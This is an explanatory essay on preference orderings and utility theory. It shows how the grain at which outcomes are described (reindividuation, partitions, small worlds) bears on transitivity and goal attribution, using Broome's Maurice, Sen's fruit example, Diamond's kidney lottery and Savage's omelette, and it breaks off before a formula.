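# Preference orderings and the grain of goals: how the description of outcomes decides which goals behaviour shows

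## Preference orderings, utility functions and the grain of outcomes

In decision theory and economics, a preference ordering is a ranking of outcomes from better to worse that represents what an agent wants. The agent may be a person, a household, an animal or a computer program. An outcome can be a situation at one moment, a whole course of events, a basket of goods, or anything else that a sentence can describe. Theorists therefore have to decide what the outcomes are and how finely to distinguish them before ranking them, and that decision affects which goals the agent seems to have.

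A man gets up from his desk and walks to the café on the corner. He may want coffee from any café, coffee from this café only, or just a break. His next half hour could go four ways: he drinks coffee at the corner café, drinks coffee at another café, sits on a bench without coffee, or stays at his desk. If he wants coffee from any café, the two café outcomes tie for first and the other two tie for last. If he wants only this café's coffee, the corner café ranks first and the other three outcomes tie below it. If he wants a break, all the outcomes tie for first except staying at his desk.

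The corner café is at the top of all three rankings, alone or in a tie, so a neighbour who sees only the walk cannot tell which ranking is the man's. If the list is shortened to two entries, "goes to the corner café" and "stays at his desk", the three rankings become identical. Nobody can say which goal the ordering should rank without first settling what is on the list.

### Completeness and transitivity

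The basic comparison in the formal theory is "at least as good as". An agent strictly prefers A to B when she finds A at least as good as B but not the reverse. She is indifferent when she finds each at least as good as the other. Her comparisons form a preference ordering if they are complete and transitive, the two conditions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) takes as its starting point. Completeness means that for any two outcomes, she finds at least one of them at least as good as the other. Transitivity means that if she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, she also finds A at least as good as C. Her whole ordering over the outcomes under consideration is her value system.

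Completeness requires that, for any two outcomes, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. This is a mild demand when the outcomes are investment portfolios. It is harder to accept that a reasonable person must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. If a preference is only a pattern in choices, as some economists hold, completeness follows automatically, since a person who has to choose will choose something. Most philosophers instead take preferences to be judgements that explain choices, and a person can lack such a judgement. Many decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that she could fill any gaps in her preferences without breaking the other rules.

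Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, also see no reason why preferences should be transitive when the basis of comparison changes from pair to pair. Someone might compare cars by whichever feature strikes her most in each pair. She finds B at least as good as A because it is no slower, and C at least as good as B because it is no less safe, but she prefers A to C because it is more beautiful. The usual reply is that people with cyclic preferences can spend money and end up with only what they started with. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she likes. She starts with A, swaps it for C, swaps C for B, and swaps B for A, which leaves her with the same stamp and thirty cents poorer. The argument works only if she keeps paying regardless of her earlier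 swaps, and a collector who remembers them might refuse.

### From order to numbers

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes and equal numbers for ties. For example, a traveller might prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can number each city by counting the cities on the list, itself included, that it is at least as good as. Cardiff gets 3, Bangkok 2 and Amsterdam 1. This method works for any finite list if her preferences are complete and transitive, and no numbers will work otherwise. With infinitely many outcomes, the theory needs further conditions.

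We could replace the numbers 3, 2 and 1 with 1000, 2 and −5, because both sets put the cities in the same order, and order is all that this kind of utility function represents. So we can't conclude from the first set that Cardiff is three times as good as Bangkok, or from the second that Bangkok is a near-disaster. Economists call such utilities ordinal.

Ordinal utilities are not enough to choose between options whose outcomes depend on chance. *Values*, a short article on agent foundations (the theoretical study of what makes something an agent, which some researchers pursue to help with AI alignment), calls an ordering over states of the world arguably the weakest way to represent values. It gives the example of a fork in the road, where going left leaves the world as it is and going right leads to either something good or something bad. An agent that knows only that good is better than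 neutral and neutral is better than bad can't decide which way to go.

She also cannot compare gambles by averaging her ordinal numbers, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory shows. One gamble gives even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But the 5 only marks an outcome as the best of the four, so 10 would work just as well. The averages would then be 3 and 5, and the second gamble would look better, although no preference over the outcomes has changed.

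We can use lotteries to measure how far apart the outcomes are in the traveller's preferences. Suppose she can choose either Bangkok for certain or a ticket that gives her Cardiff with some chance and Amsterdam otherwise, and she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. If we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, the ticket's expected utility, which is the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its chance, is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. Because she is indifferent between the ticket and Bangkok, Bangkok's utility is also 3/4. If she had been indifferent at a chance of 1/10, Bangkok's utility would be 1/10. She ranks the three cities in the same order in both cases, so we need the lottery to tell the two cases apart.

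This procedure assumes that she judges lotteries by their expected utility. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions her preferences must meet for this to hold. Her preferences must be complete and transitive over lotteries as well as over sure prizes. They must be continuous, meaning that whenever she ranks three prospects, some lottery between the best and the worst is as good to her as the middle one. They must also satisfy independence. If she finds Bangkok at least as good as Amsterdam, she must find a coin-flip between Bangkok and Cardiff at least as good as a coin-flip between Amsterdam and Cardiff, and the same must hold for any other probability and any other common prize. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem states that an agent meets these four conditions exactly when there are utilities for the prizes such that she always prefers the lottery with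 the higher expected utility.

Those utilities are much less arbitrary than ordinal ones. Once someone picks a zero and a unit, the other values are fixed. If Amsterdam is at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok has to be at 4, three quarters of the way between them. The utilities still do not allow comparisons between people. Two travellers could give identical answers about every lottery even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other sees it only as the least bad option.

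Continuity and independence both have critics. Continuity implies that some chance of death is small enough to accept for ten dollars. Many people deny this, yet they would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. The objection to independence is stronger, since many people violate it in a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s, and they often stand by their answers afterwards.

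### Partitions, refining and coarsening

The theorem does not specify how much detail a prize includes. "Cardiff" covers Cardiff in the rain and Cardiff in the sun, alone or in company. Theorists describe this level of detail precisely with a partition, a division of all the possibilities into cells that do not overlap and leave nothing out. The grain of a description is how fine its partition is. Splitting cells into smaller ones refines the partition, and merging them coarsens it.

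The requirement that cells do not overlap is easy to break in ordinary speech. A woman who says she would rather have a dog than a cat leaves out the possibility of having both. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences points out, she may mean that she prefers a dog and no cat to a cat and no dog. If she already owns a cat, she may mean that she would like a dog as well, and if she already owns a dog, she may mean that she doesn't want a cat too. With a partition of four cells (neither animal, only a dog, only a cat, both), she can specify which she means.

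Describing outcomes at a finer grain separates possibilities that really differ, and an agent may have good reason to rank them differently. Rewording a description leaves the outcome the same. For example, a person who receives $300 and then another $100 ends up with the same $400 as a person who receives $500 and hands back $100. Another reference article, also titled *Decision Theory*, lists among the core principles of expected utility theory that logically equivalent redescriptions should not change preferences, and notes that people often violate this principle.

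An agent's model of the world also limits the grain of the outcomes it can rank. *Values* stresses that an agent has to define its values on this model, which is usually a vastly simplified version of the world. Each state of the model is a cell of a partition and contains many states of the world, which the agent cannot rank against one another. When learning changes the model, the cells change too, and the agent's old values may no longer apply to anything in the new model.

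Coarsening can either preserve or destroy an ordering. Suppose an agent strictly prefers a to b, b to c, and c to d, and the outcomes are merged into two cells, {a,b} and {c,d}. She prefers every outcome in {a,b} to every outcome in {c,d}, so she can still rank the first cell above the second. The coarser ordering omits only her preferences within each cell.

If we now merge a with d, and b with c, the cell {a,d} contains the best and worst outcomes, and {b,c} contains the two in between. An optimist who judges a cell by its best member puts {a,d} first, and a pessimist who judges it by its worst member puts {b,c} first. The original ranking doesn't support either judgement over the other. To compare the cells, the agent would need to know how likely each member is and how large the gaps between them are, so that she could average over the members of each cell.

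The remaining way to make two pairs, a with c and b with d, falls between these two cases. The ranking alone does not decide it, because {a,c} might turn out to be c and {b,d} might turn out to be b, which is better than c. But if the two members of each pair are equally likely, an expected-utility maximiser prefers {a,c} however large or small the gaps in utility are, because a is better than b and c is better than d.

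A ranking of cells doesn't determine the order of the outcomes within each cell. Suppose we know only that everything in {a,b} is preferred to everything in {c,d}. Then a may be better than b, worse than b, or equally good, and the same three possibilities exist for c and d, so nine fine orderings are consistent with this one coarse ordering.

### Indifference as a partition

Every preference ordering also defines a partition of the outcomes. Each cell contains all the outcomes that the agent finds exactly as good as one another, and is strictly better or worse than every other cell. Merging the outcomes in a cell removes only differences that the agent does not care about.

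The three rankings of the man at the café are three such partitions of the same four outcomes. If he wants coffee, the line separates the two cafés from the bench and the desk. If he wants this café's coffee, it separates the corner café from the other three outcomes, and if he wants a break, it separates the desk from the other three. A goal that he can only reach or miss divides the outcomes into two cells and ranks one above the other. He is indifferent between outcomes in the same cell, so we identify his goal by finding which outcomes he is indifferent between.

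Indifference sorts outcomes into separate cells only if it is transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences describes a thousand cups of coffee, the first with no sugar and each later cup with one more grain, up to 999. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker who dislikes sweet coffee is indifferent between each cup and the next, but she is not indifferent between the first and the last. Her indifference is therefore not transitive, and neither is her relation "at least as good as". No partition of the cups matches her indifference, because any boundary would separate two cups that taste the same to her. One repair is to give each cup a utility and say that she prefers one cup to another only when the gap exceeds a fixed threshold of noticeability. This describes her well, but it gives up the definition of a preference ordering.

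### Reading preferences off choices

Economists often start from observed choices and infer the preferences behind them, a method known as revealed preference that goes back to a 1938 proposal by Paul Samuelson. In its simplest form, an observer who sees someone pick X from a menu that also contains Y concludes that she finds X at least as good as Y. With enough menus, the observer can try to build a whole ordering or, as with records of people's shopping, test whether one exists. The method assumes that the observer describes the options as the chooser does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who politely declines the last apple in the fruit basket but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. An observer who records only "apple" and "nothing" would conclude that she prefers nothing to an apple in the first case and an apple to nothing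 in the second. Erna sees taking the last piece of fruit and taking one of two pieces as different acts, but the observer records both as "apple".

### Three kinds of grain

People who disagree about the right grain for a goal may be disagreeing about different things, the most familiar being how detailed the description should be. "A hot drink", "a coffee" and "a coffee from the corner café" are successively narrower, and each separates outcomes that the one before groups together. A description can also include more than the physical features of the end result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory notes that an outcome can include that the agent lied to bring it about, so someone who cares about honesty can rank the same result differently depending on how she reached it.

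Grain can also concern length of time. A state describes the world at one moment, while a history is a sequence of states and actions. If the man at the café cares only about where he is at a quarter past eleven, every route that leads to the same table by then falls into one cell. If he also cares about the walk, those routes fall into different cells. Economists who study saving similarly rank streams of dated goods, in which a meal today and the same meal next year are separate entries. The length of the period matters even when the description of each moment stays the same. The man may prefer coffee to no coffee on each morning of the week, and still prefer a week with three coffees to a week with five. Someone who watches him for one morning and someone who asks him about his weeks will each have evidence for the goals they attribute to him, but those goals will differ.

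The remaining kind is position in a chain of means and ends. The man walks to get a cup of coffee, drinks it to wake up, and wants to be awake so he can finish a report. Having the coffee is an intermediate goal, a state he seeks because it leads to another. Economists face the same problem when they rank bundles of goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences notes that whether a person prefers a load of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. We may therefore learn little about her from a ranking of the materials until we know how she will use them.

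Moving along such a chain is different from adding detail. Whether he has a cup of coffee and whether he is awake are separate questions, and all four combinations of answers can occur. He can drink decaf and doze off, or sleep well the night before and need no cup at all. So neither the partition by cups nor the partition by wakefulness refines the other. On most mornings this makes no difference to what he does, but it matters when the café has only decaf left and he has to decide whether to stay.

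## Maurice's holiday: when a finer description makes inconsistent choices consistent

Preferences that run in a circle violate transitivity, so no utility function can represent them. Describing the outcomes more finely sometimes removes the circle. The standard example is Maurice, whom the philosopher John Broome discusses in *Weighing Goods* (1991).

Maurice is choosing a holiday from two options at a time. Between home and Rome he chooses home, because visiting cities bores him. Between Rome and mountaineering he chooses Rome, because mountaineering frightens him. Between mountaineering and home he chooses mountaineering, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. Choosing Rome over mountaineering doesn't trouble him in the same way, because he thinks of that choice as cultured.

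He therefore prefers home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home. These preferences form a cycle, but his reasons make sense, so it is hard to call him irrational.

Maurice can reply that "home" covers two different outcomes. He gets a quiet week whether he turns down Rome or mountaineering, but if he turns down mountaineering, he also knows that he was afraid. Philosophers call this redescription reindividuation, because it splits what was originally described as one outcome into two. The table shows his choices under both descriptions, with utilities for the four finer outcomes in brackets.

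| Options | With three outcomes | With four outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | Home over Rome | Home having turned down Rome (4) over Rome (3) |
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome over mountaineering | Rome (3) over mountaineering (2) |
| Mountaineering or home | Mountaineering over home | Mountaineering (2) over home having turned down mountaineering (1) |

Maurice makes the same choices in both columns, but they fit an ordering only as described in the right-hand column. The outcome "home" combines the best and worst of the four finer outcomes, so it can't be ranked consistently against Rome and the mountains.

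### Why the repair works for any cycle

People with much worse reasons than Maurice's can make their choices consistent in the same way. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) describes an investor called Herb, who is choosing between shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen. Herb wants only the highest return. But he hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, or Volkswagen when the alternative is Renault, and he likes the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Renault. So he prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. These preferences seem confused, because the shares he turns down have no effect on his return. Yet he can remove the cycle by splitting "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", and ranking the first at the top and the second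 at the bottom.

If we label each option with the alternative to it, no set of choices between pairs can violate transitivity, whatever the options are. Ten options, for example, make 45 pairs and 90 labelled options. Each labelled option occurs in exactly one pair, and a violation needs options that occur in more than one. Other fine descriptions have a similar effect. An economist can explain away an inconsistent shopping record by treating bread on Monday and bread on Tuesday as different goods, and if outcomes are whole histories, any behaviour maximises some utility function.

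Broome built an argument on this problem. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets it out in seven steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice seems rational, but his preferences over home, Rome and mountaineering are not transitive.
3. If we split "home" in two, his preferences are transitive after all, so he is no counterexample.
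4. If people may split outcomes however they like, they can remove every cycle in this way, and transitivity forbids nothing.
5. Some rule must therefore limit the splitting. Either certain differences are not enough to make two outcomes, or they are enough but a rational person must be indifferent between the two.
6. People who hold that no preference is irrational in itself cannot accept either kind of rule.
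7. They must therefore allow any pattern of choices whatever, or give up their view.

### Broome's rule and the Humean

Broome states the rule in two ways. In the first, two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In the second, we may distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but rationality requires us to be indifferent between any two that do not differ in such a way, which Broome calls a rational requirement of indifference.

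The two forms have the same effect on Maurice. Suppose there is no good reason to prefer staying at home after turning down Rome to staying at home after turning down mountaineering. If these count as one outcome, he has the original cycle. He still has a cycle if they count as two, because he must then be indifferent between them. He prefers staying at home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to a way of staying at home that is exactly as good as the first.

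Accounts differ on how Broome decides whether Maurice has a good reason. Mamou reports that Broome's rule makes the two cases of staying at home the same outcome. According to Filipović, Broome allows Maurice to treat them as different if staying at home really would be cowardly, because cowardice makes the outcome worse. Filipović's account fits the rule better, since the rule can't be applied to Maurice until someone has decided whether cowardice is a reason. Herb has no good reason on either account, provided that the alternative doesn't affect how good a Fiat share is.

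The rule is a problem for followers of David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) divides Humeans into extreme and moderate. Extreme Humeans hold that no preference can be irrational, either alone or in combination with others. Moderate Humeans agree about single preferences but hold that some combinations are irrational, such as a cycle, or a preference for the worse of two means when the person cares only about their results.

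Many decision theorists are moderate Humeans in this sense. For example, Bradley's *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2015) proposes principles that require people to be consistent without requiring them to value any particular thing. Thoma notes that theorists often interpret expected utility theory as an account of how to take suitable means to one's ends, whatever those ends are.

A requirement of indifference differs from a consistency condition because it can make a single preference irrational. Under Broome's rule, anyone who prefers one of Herb's two Fiat outcomes to the other is irrational, whatever else she prefers. Moderate Humeans can't accept this, but without a rule of this kind their consistency conditions place no limit on what anyone chooses. Broome concludes that they must either become extreme Humeans or stop being Humeans.

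Filipović changes Maurice's story to show that the rule is also hard to apply. In the new version, Maurice knows that if he stays at home he will watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly watching it after refusing to climb one. He would not feel silly staying at home after turning down Rome. His preferences form the same cycle as before, and he could remove it by separating "home, feeling silly" from "home, not feeling silly". If an unpleasant feeling is enough to make the outcome worse, Herb's hatred of certain pairings might be enough too, and Broome would need a list of the feelings that count. If it is not enough, Maurice may wonder why he should follow a rule that ignores something he cares about.

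This objection shows that nobody can apply the rule without a view about what makes an outcome good, which Humeans hoped to leave to each person. The rule could still be true, since clear cases can exist alongside unclear ones.

### Splitting by what the agent cares about

Other philosophers would use Maurice's own concerns to decide whether two outcomes are the same. Philip Pettit argued in 1991 that people want or avoid things because of the properties those things have. In Mamou's illustration, John wants to go to the cinema, but going would disappoint his mother, who hopes to spend the evening with him. John's attitude to going to the cinema makes sense only once we know which of its properties matter to him. Pettit concluded that decision theory is incomplete because it starts from attitudes to outcomes but has no account of when two outcomes are the same. That account has to come from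 our everyday understanding of what motivates people.

Maurice's split is easy to defend on this view because cowardice influences his choice, but Herb's choice is also influenced by a property, that of being an alternative to Volkswagen. If we look only for the properties that influence a person, we can explain both men's choices but have no ground for criticising Herb's.

James Dreier proposed a stricter test in 1996. He would ask Maurice to imagine staying at home with nothing cowardly about it, as when he has turned down Rome, and to compare that with mountaineering. Maurice's finer ordering ranks staying at home in this way above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering, so transitivity still requires him to prefer it to mountaineering. If he does, his preferences are transitive, but they are irrational if he would still rather climb or had never noticed the cycle.

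Maurice can never act on this preference. If mountaineering is one of his options, staying at home means turning it down. Dreier calls such preferences non-practical. They do not fit the definition that Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, takes from economics textbooks, which says that a person prefers A to B if she would choose A when she had the choice. Dreier has to assume that Maurice can discover his preferences by imagining cases, so an observer who records only his choices cannot carry out the test.

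Mamou argues that the test can give the wrong answer even when people report their preferences accurately. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice for other reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home. She loves Rome even more than skiing, but being there when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick, so she prefers home to Rome. Nothing in her story suggests that she would prefer any version of staying at home to the mountains, so she fails the test, although her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's. Alanis is like Mauricette, except that she prefers staying at home to skiing when staying at home comes with the relief of having avoided a homesick week in Rome. She passes the test, but that preference doesn't explain her cycle.

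Dreier could answer both examples by splitting the outcome that each woman's reason concerns. For Mauricette, that outcome is Rome. "Rome having turned down mountaineering" goes at the top of her ranking and "Rome having turned down home" at the bottom, and she passes if she prefers the first of these to home. Mamou foresees a reply of this kind and objects that people would then have to examine all such comparisons before they could claim to be rational. The number of comparisons grows quickly. If we label each of the three holidays with the alternative turned down, there are six outcomes and fifteen pairs, and only three of those pairs are choices anyone could face.

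Herb is a more serious problem for Dreier. As Filipović points out, Herb may well prefer "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" to Volkswagen, and he may have every other non-practical preference Dreier requires. He then passes Dreier's test, but the test doesn't explain why his choices still seem irrational.

### Taking the description as given

Mamou replies to Broome by rejecting the sixth step of the argument. Decision theorists start from a description of a problem and assume that it includes everything the agent cares about. When they list only sums of money in a textbook problem about bets on a coloured ball, for example, they assume that the agent does not care about the colour for its own sake. They then test her preferences for consistency under that description, but decision theory contains no rules for choosing the description.

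Maurice must therefore decide which description is complete. If only the three holidays matter to him, his preferences are irrational, but if the cowardice matters too, there are four outcomes and his preferences are consistent. He cannot claim that both descriptions are complete and switch between them. On Mamou's account, moderate Humeanism applies only after this choice, so moderate Humeans need neither accept nor reject limits on splitting outcomes. Those limits belong to a separate theory of representation, which nobody has yet worked out.

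Mamou applies the same reasoning to a well-known experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a disease threatens 600 people. Most subjects prefer a programme that saves 200 people for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the certain option is described as 400 people dying, most prefer the gamble. These choices are usually judged inconsistent, because the numbers of deaths are the same in both versions. That judgement assumes that the subjects care only about how many people live and die, and that "saved" and "not dead" mean the same to them.

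Someone might object that Mamou's reply depends on the choice of theory. In Richard Jeffrey's version, the value of a coarse outcome is the average of the values of its finer parts, weighted by their probabilities, so splitting an outcome should change nothing. For Maurice the formula is:

value of home = P(cowardly, given home) × value of cowardly home + P(not cowardly, given home) × value of untroubled home

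Suppose untroubled home is worth 10 to Maurice, Rome 6, mountaineering 4 and cowardly home 0. If he thinks staying at home is as likely to be cowardly as not, plain "home" is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5, which puts it between Rome and mountaineering, so there is no cycle. But when Maurice chooses, he knows what he is turning down. The probability of cowardice is 0 if the alternative is Rome and 1 if it is mountaineering, so "home" is worth 10 in the first choice and 0 in the second. Even with averaging, we still have to ask which description he is using. Mamou adds that someone who hears more in the word "home" than the speaker meant may have misunderstood the offer, but is not being irrational.

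Mamou's reply defends the formal theory against the charge of emptiness, but it helps the moderate Humean less. Herb can say that the alternative to each share is highly relevant to him, and that his complete description has four outcomes. As Filipović argues, a theory of representation that accepts whatever people find relevant would have to accept Herb's description. A theory that rejected his description would need a standard that does not come from his own interests, and the Humean would face Broome's problem again. Mamou concedes that an argument against Humeanism might still succeed at this earlier stage.

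### Keeping the coarse description

Filipović concludes that the search for limits on splitting outcomes is hopeless and proposes to stop splitting them. On this view, outcomes should be things a person can choose, exchange and end up with regardless of the alternatives. Maurice then has three outcomes, and his fear of looking cowardly is a reason for choosing one of them rather than part of it. A description can still include some history. For example, $100 from a thief's haul and $100 from a gift (Dreier's example) are different outcomes, because the difference does not depend on what else was available.

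Maurice's preferences are then cyclic again, and Filipović accepts that they can be rational. He treats transitivity as a requirement only in some kinds of decision. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument.

The finer description would not stop someone from taking Maurice's money through a series of swaps, as with the stamp collector. Suppose he has a mountaineering trip booked. He pays a little to exchange it for Rome, and a little more to stay at home instead. A trader then offers him the mountaineering trip again. Staying at home would now be cowardly, so he pays a third time to get back the trip he started with. His ordering of the four outcomes was transitive throughout. Broome thinks this is unfair to Maurice, because the trader's offer spoils the untroubled stay at home he had paid for, much as if someone stole his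 shirt and sold it back to him. Filipović replies that the trader has no secret information, and that an argument for transitivity based on exploitation ought to show that transitive people are safe from this kind of trade.

Filipović's reply is convincing as far as the argument from exploitation goes. Traders deal in tickets and shares, so the argument applies to outcomes at the grain of things people can trade. At that grain, Maurice looks both reasonable and intransitive. Filipović also cites Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig, who reviewed more than a hundred studies and found no evidence that people who broke the axioms were losing money in this way.

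Filipović suggests that Maurice take the first acceptable option, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. If all three holidays are acceptable and Rome comes up first, he goes to Rome and ignores later offers. The trader gets nothing, but the order of the offers now decides where Maurice goes, and his preferences no longer have any influence. Herb could use the same method, so Filipović still has to explain where transitivity applies and where it does not. He presents the proposal only as a sketch.

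### A guest and the fruit

In 1993 the economist Amartya Sen gave examples in which good manners have the same effect as Maurice's fear of cowardice. In the one that Mamou retells, a host lets her guest choose between two pieces of fruit and keeps the other for herself. The guest takes a large apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but between the two apples he politely takes the small one. His preferences form a cycle, so they seem to break transitivity. They become consistent if "large apple" is split according to what it leaves the host. He then ranks taking the large apple and leaving an orange highest, and taking the large apple and leaving the small one lowest.

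Erna, like Sen's better-known guest, takes an apple only if it is not the last piece of fruit. She seems to break contraction consistency. Under this condition, someone who chooses an option from a large menu should also choose it from any smaller menu that still contains it, unless another option ties with it. Anyone who always picks the highest available option in one fixed ordering satisfies this condition, so no ordering of "apple", "orange" and "nothing" fits Erna's choices.

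We can restore the ordering by counting the last piece of fruit as a separate outcome, but the observer then needs to know about table manners, which a list of the fruit Erna chose doesn't include. If we described each option by its entire menu, no two menus would have an option in common, and what she does at one dinner would be no evidence about what she will do at the next. "The last piece" is a better description because it applies to other menus. It leads us to expect that she will also decline a lone pear, so we would be wrong about her if she took it.

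### A fair lottery for one kidney

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond described a case in which the problem comes from chance rather than from which options are available. In a familiar version, a doctor has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally and have equal claims to it. The doctor is indifferent between giving it to Ann and giving it to Bob, but she would rather toss a coin than give it directly to either, because a toss gives both a fair chance.

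Her preference seems to violate independence, the condition on lotteries in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. If Ann's getting the kidney and Bob's getting it are equally good, replacing one with the other in half of a lottery should make no difference. A coin toss between Ann and Bob should then be exactly as good as a toss that gives Ann the kidney either way. If each outcome has a utility of 1, the toss between Ann and Bob has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, the same as giving Ann the kidney directly, so the doctor has no reason to toss the coin.

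She can describe the outcomes more finely, so that "Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss" differs from "Ann gets the kidney because the doctor picked her", and likewise for Bob. If the outcomes with a fair toss are worth 1.2 and the others 1, the toss has an expected utility of 1.2 and is the better choice. Broome's rule allows this split if fairness is a good reason for preferring one outcome to another. In an interview, Broome says that fairness requires people's claims to be satisfied in proportion, which he thinks explains why lotteries are fair. A fair toss gives Ann and Bob equal chances of a kidney that only one of them can have.

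Redescribing the outcomes creates a problem within the theory itself. The theorem assumes that the doctor can rank lotteries with any probabilities over the outcomes, including one that yields a given outcome for certain. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, which also derives probabilities from preferences, similarly assumes that people can rank acts that lead to the same outcome however the facts they are unsure of turn out. With the finer outcomes, one of these acts gives Ann the kidney after a fair toss whichever way the coin lands. But a toss that Ann is certain to win is not fair, so the doctor must rank an act that could not exist.

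## Savage's omelette: coarse outcomes that contain further uncertainty

A doctor who cares about fairness has a special reason to describe outcomes finely, but almost any outcome that people can put into words leaves open other facts that matter to them. One example is the omelette in Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954, revised 1972).

In the story, a cook takes over an omelette after someone else has broken five good eggs into a bowl. A sixth egg, which may be rotten, lies beside the bowl, and he has to use it now or waste it. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away.

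| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, and five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, and one good egg destroyed | Five-egg omelette |

Savage defines an outcome as anything that may happen to the person, and an act as an assignment of one outcome to each circumstance. Two acts that have the same outcome in every circumstance count as the same act.

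Savage refines the table to deal with two of the things it leaves out. The cook may not know whether one rotten egg would spoil an omelette. There are then four circumstances instead of two, because the egg may be good or rotten, and a rotten egg either would or would not spoil the rest. He may also wonder what he will eat if the omelette is ruined. "Break it into the bowl" then becomes several acts, such as one in which he has toast if that happens and another in which he takes the family to a restaurant.

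### An omelette with or without company

The outcomes may need refining as well. Suppose we add to Savage's example a friend who might come to breakfast. The cook values a six-egg omelette at 12 if he eats it with her and at 8 if he eats it alone. If he thinks the two are equally likely, the omelette is worth ½ × 12 + ½ × 8 = 10, so he can write 10 in the table and leave the friend out.

This works only if the chance of company is the same whatever he does. Suppose he can break the egg into the bowl straight away or ring his friend first, and ringing raises the chance of company from 1/2 to 3/4. The six-egg omelette is still worth 10 if he doesn't ring, but it is worth 3/4 × 12 + 1/4 × 8 = 11 if he does, so it has no single value. The two acts also count as one in the coarse table, because with or without the call he gets a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and no omelette if it is rotten.

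He can fix this within Savage's theory by choosing circumstances that his own act doesn't affect. Suppose the probability is 1/2 that his friend will come whatever he does, 1/4 that she will come only if he rings, and 1/4 that she won't come either way. Then the probability of company is 3/4 if he rings and 1/2 if he doesn't, as before. But including the state of the egg makes six circumstances, and he has to judge what his friend would do in situations that may never arise.

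Bradley argues that people can rarely describe a problem in the way this theory needs. Each act must have a definite outcome in each circumstance, the probability of a circumstance must not depend on the act, and the value of an outcome must not depend on the circumstance or the act. Coarse outcomes make it easier to say what each act leads to, but they are less likely to have a fixed value.

Health insurance shows how hard it is to meet all these conditions together. If the outcomes of buying a policy list only incomes and payments, they leave out any effect of health on how much a person values money. In poor health, she may value the same income more because she has to pay for help, or less because she enjoys it less. But if her health is added to the outcomes, they no longer meet the theory's requirement that outcomes be independent of the circumstances, because "full income and good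 health" can't occur when her health is poor. Being insured may also make her less careful, which changes the probability of falling ill.

### Small worlds

A complete version of the cook's table would cover every plan he could make for the rest of his life and every circumstance that might affect it. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous", since nobody could plan even a picnic that way. People instead consider a small part of the problem at a time, which he called a small world. A small world covers every possibility but ignores some of the distinctions between them. For someone who cares only about the one brown egg in a dozen, there are two circumstances, since that egg is either good or rotten. If we also consider whether each of the other eleven eggs is good or rotten, there are 4,096 circumstances, and each of the original two contains 2,048 of them.

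Outcomes in a small world are coarse too. In another of Savage's examples, Jones can buy a sedan or a convertible, each for $1,000, or keep his money. The convertible is fragile and worth having only if he gets the long holiday he hopes for somewhere warm. If someone in his family fell ill, he would rather have the cash, and if prices rose sharply, he would rather have a car. Owning the convertible is an outcome in the small world, but in the full problem it is an act with uncertain results. Savage suspected that real decisions may never come close to having a perfectly certain outcome.

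Savage therefore asked when a small world is good enough. The choices within it must satisfy the axioms of his theory. For example, a person who prefers one coarse outcome to another must not reverse that preference when she learns which small-world circumstance holds. The probabilities we infer from her choices must also match the ones she would have in the full problem. Savage found that they can differ even when she satisfies all the axioms.

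Suppose the cook will have no breakfast, which is worth 0 to him, unless he wins a six-egg omelette, and he thinks there is a 50% chance that his friend will come. We offer him a bet that pays an omelette if she comes. He will have company if he wins, so this bet is worth 0.5 × 12 = 6 to him. We also offer him a bet that pays an omelette if a wheel stops on red, which happens 60% of the time and has nothing to do with his friend. This bet is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Because he is indifferent between the two bets, we would wrongly conclude that he thinks his friend has a 60% chance of coming.

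Savage gives a general formula for the probability that we would infer for an event B from bets on a better and a worse prize:

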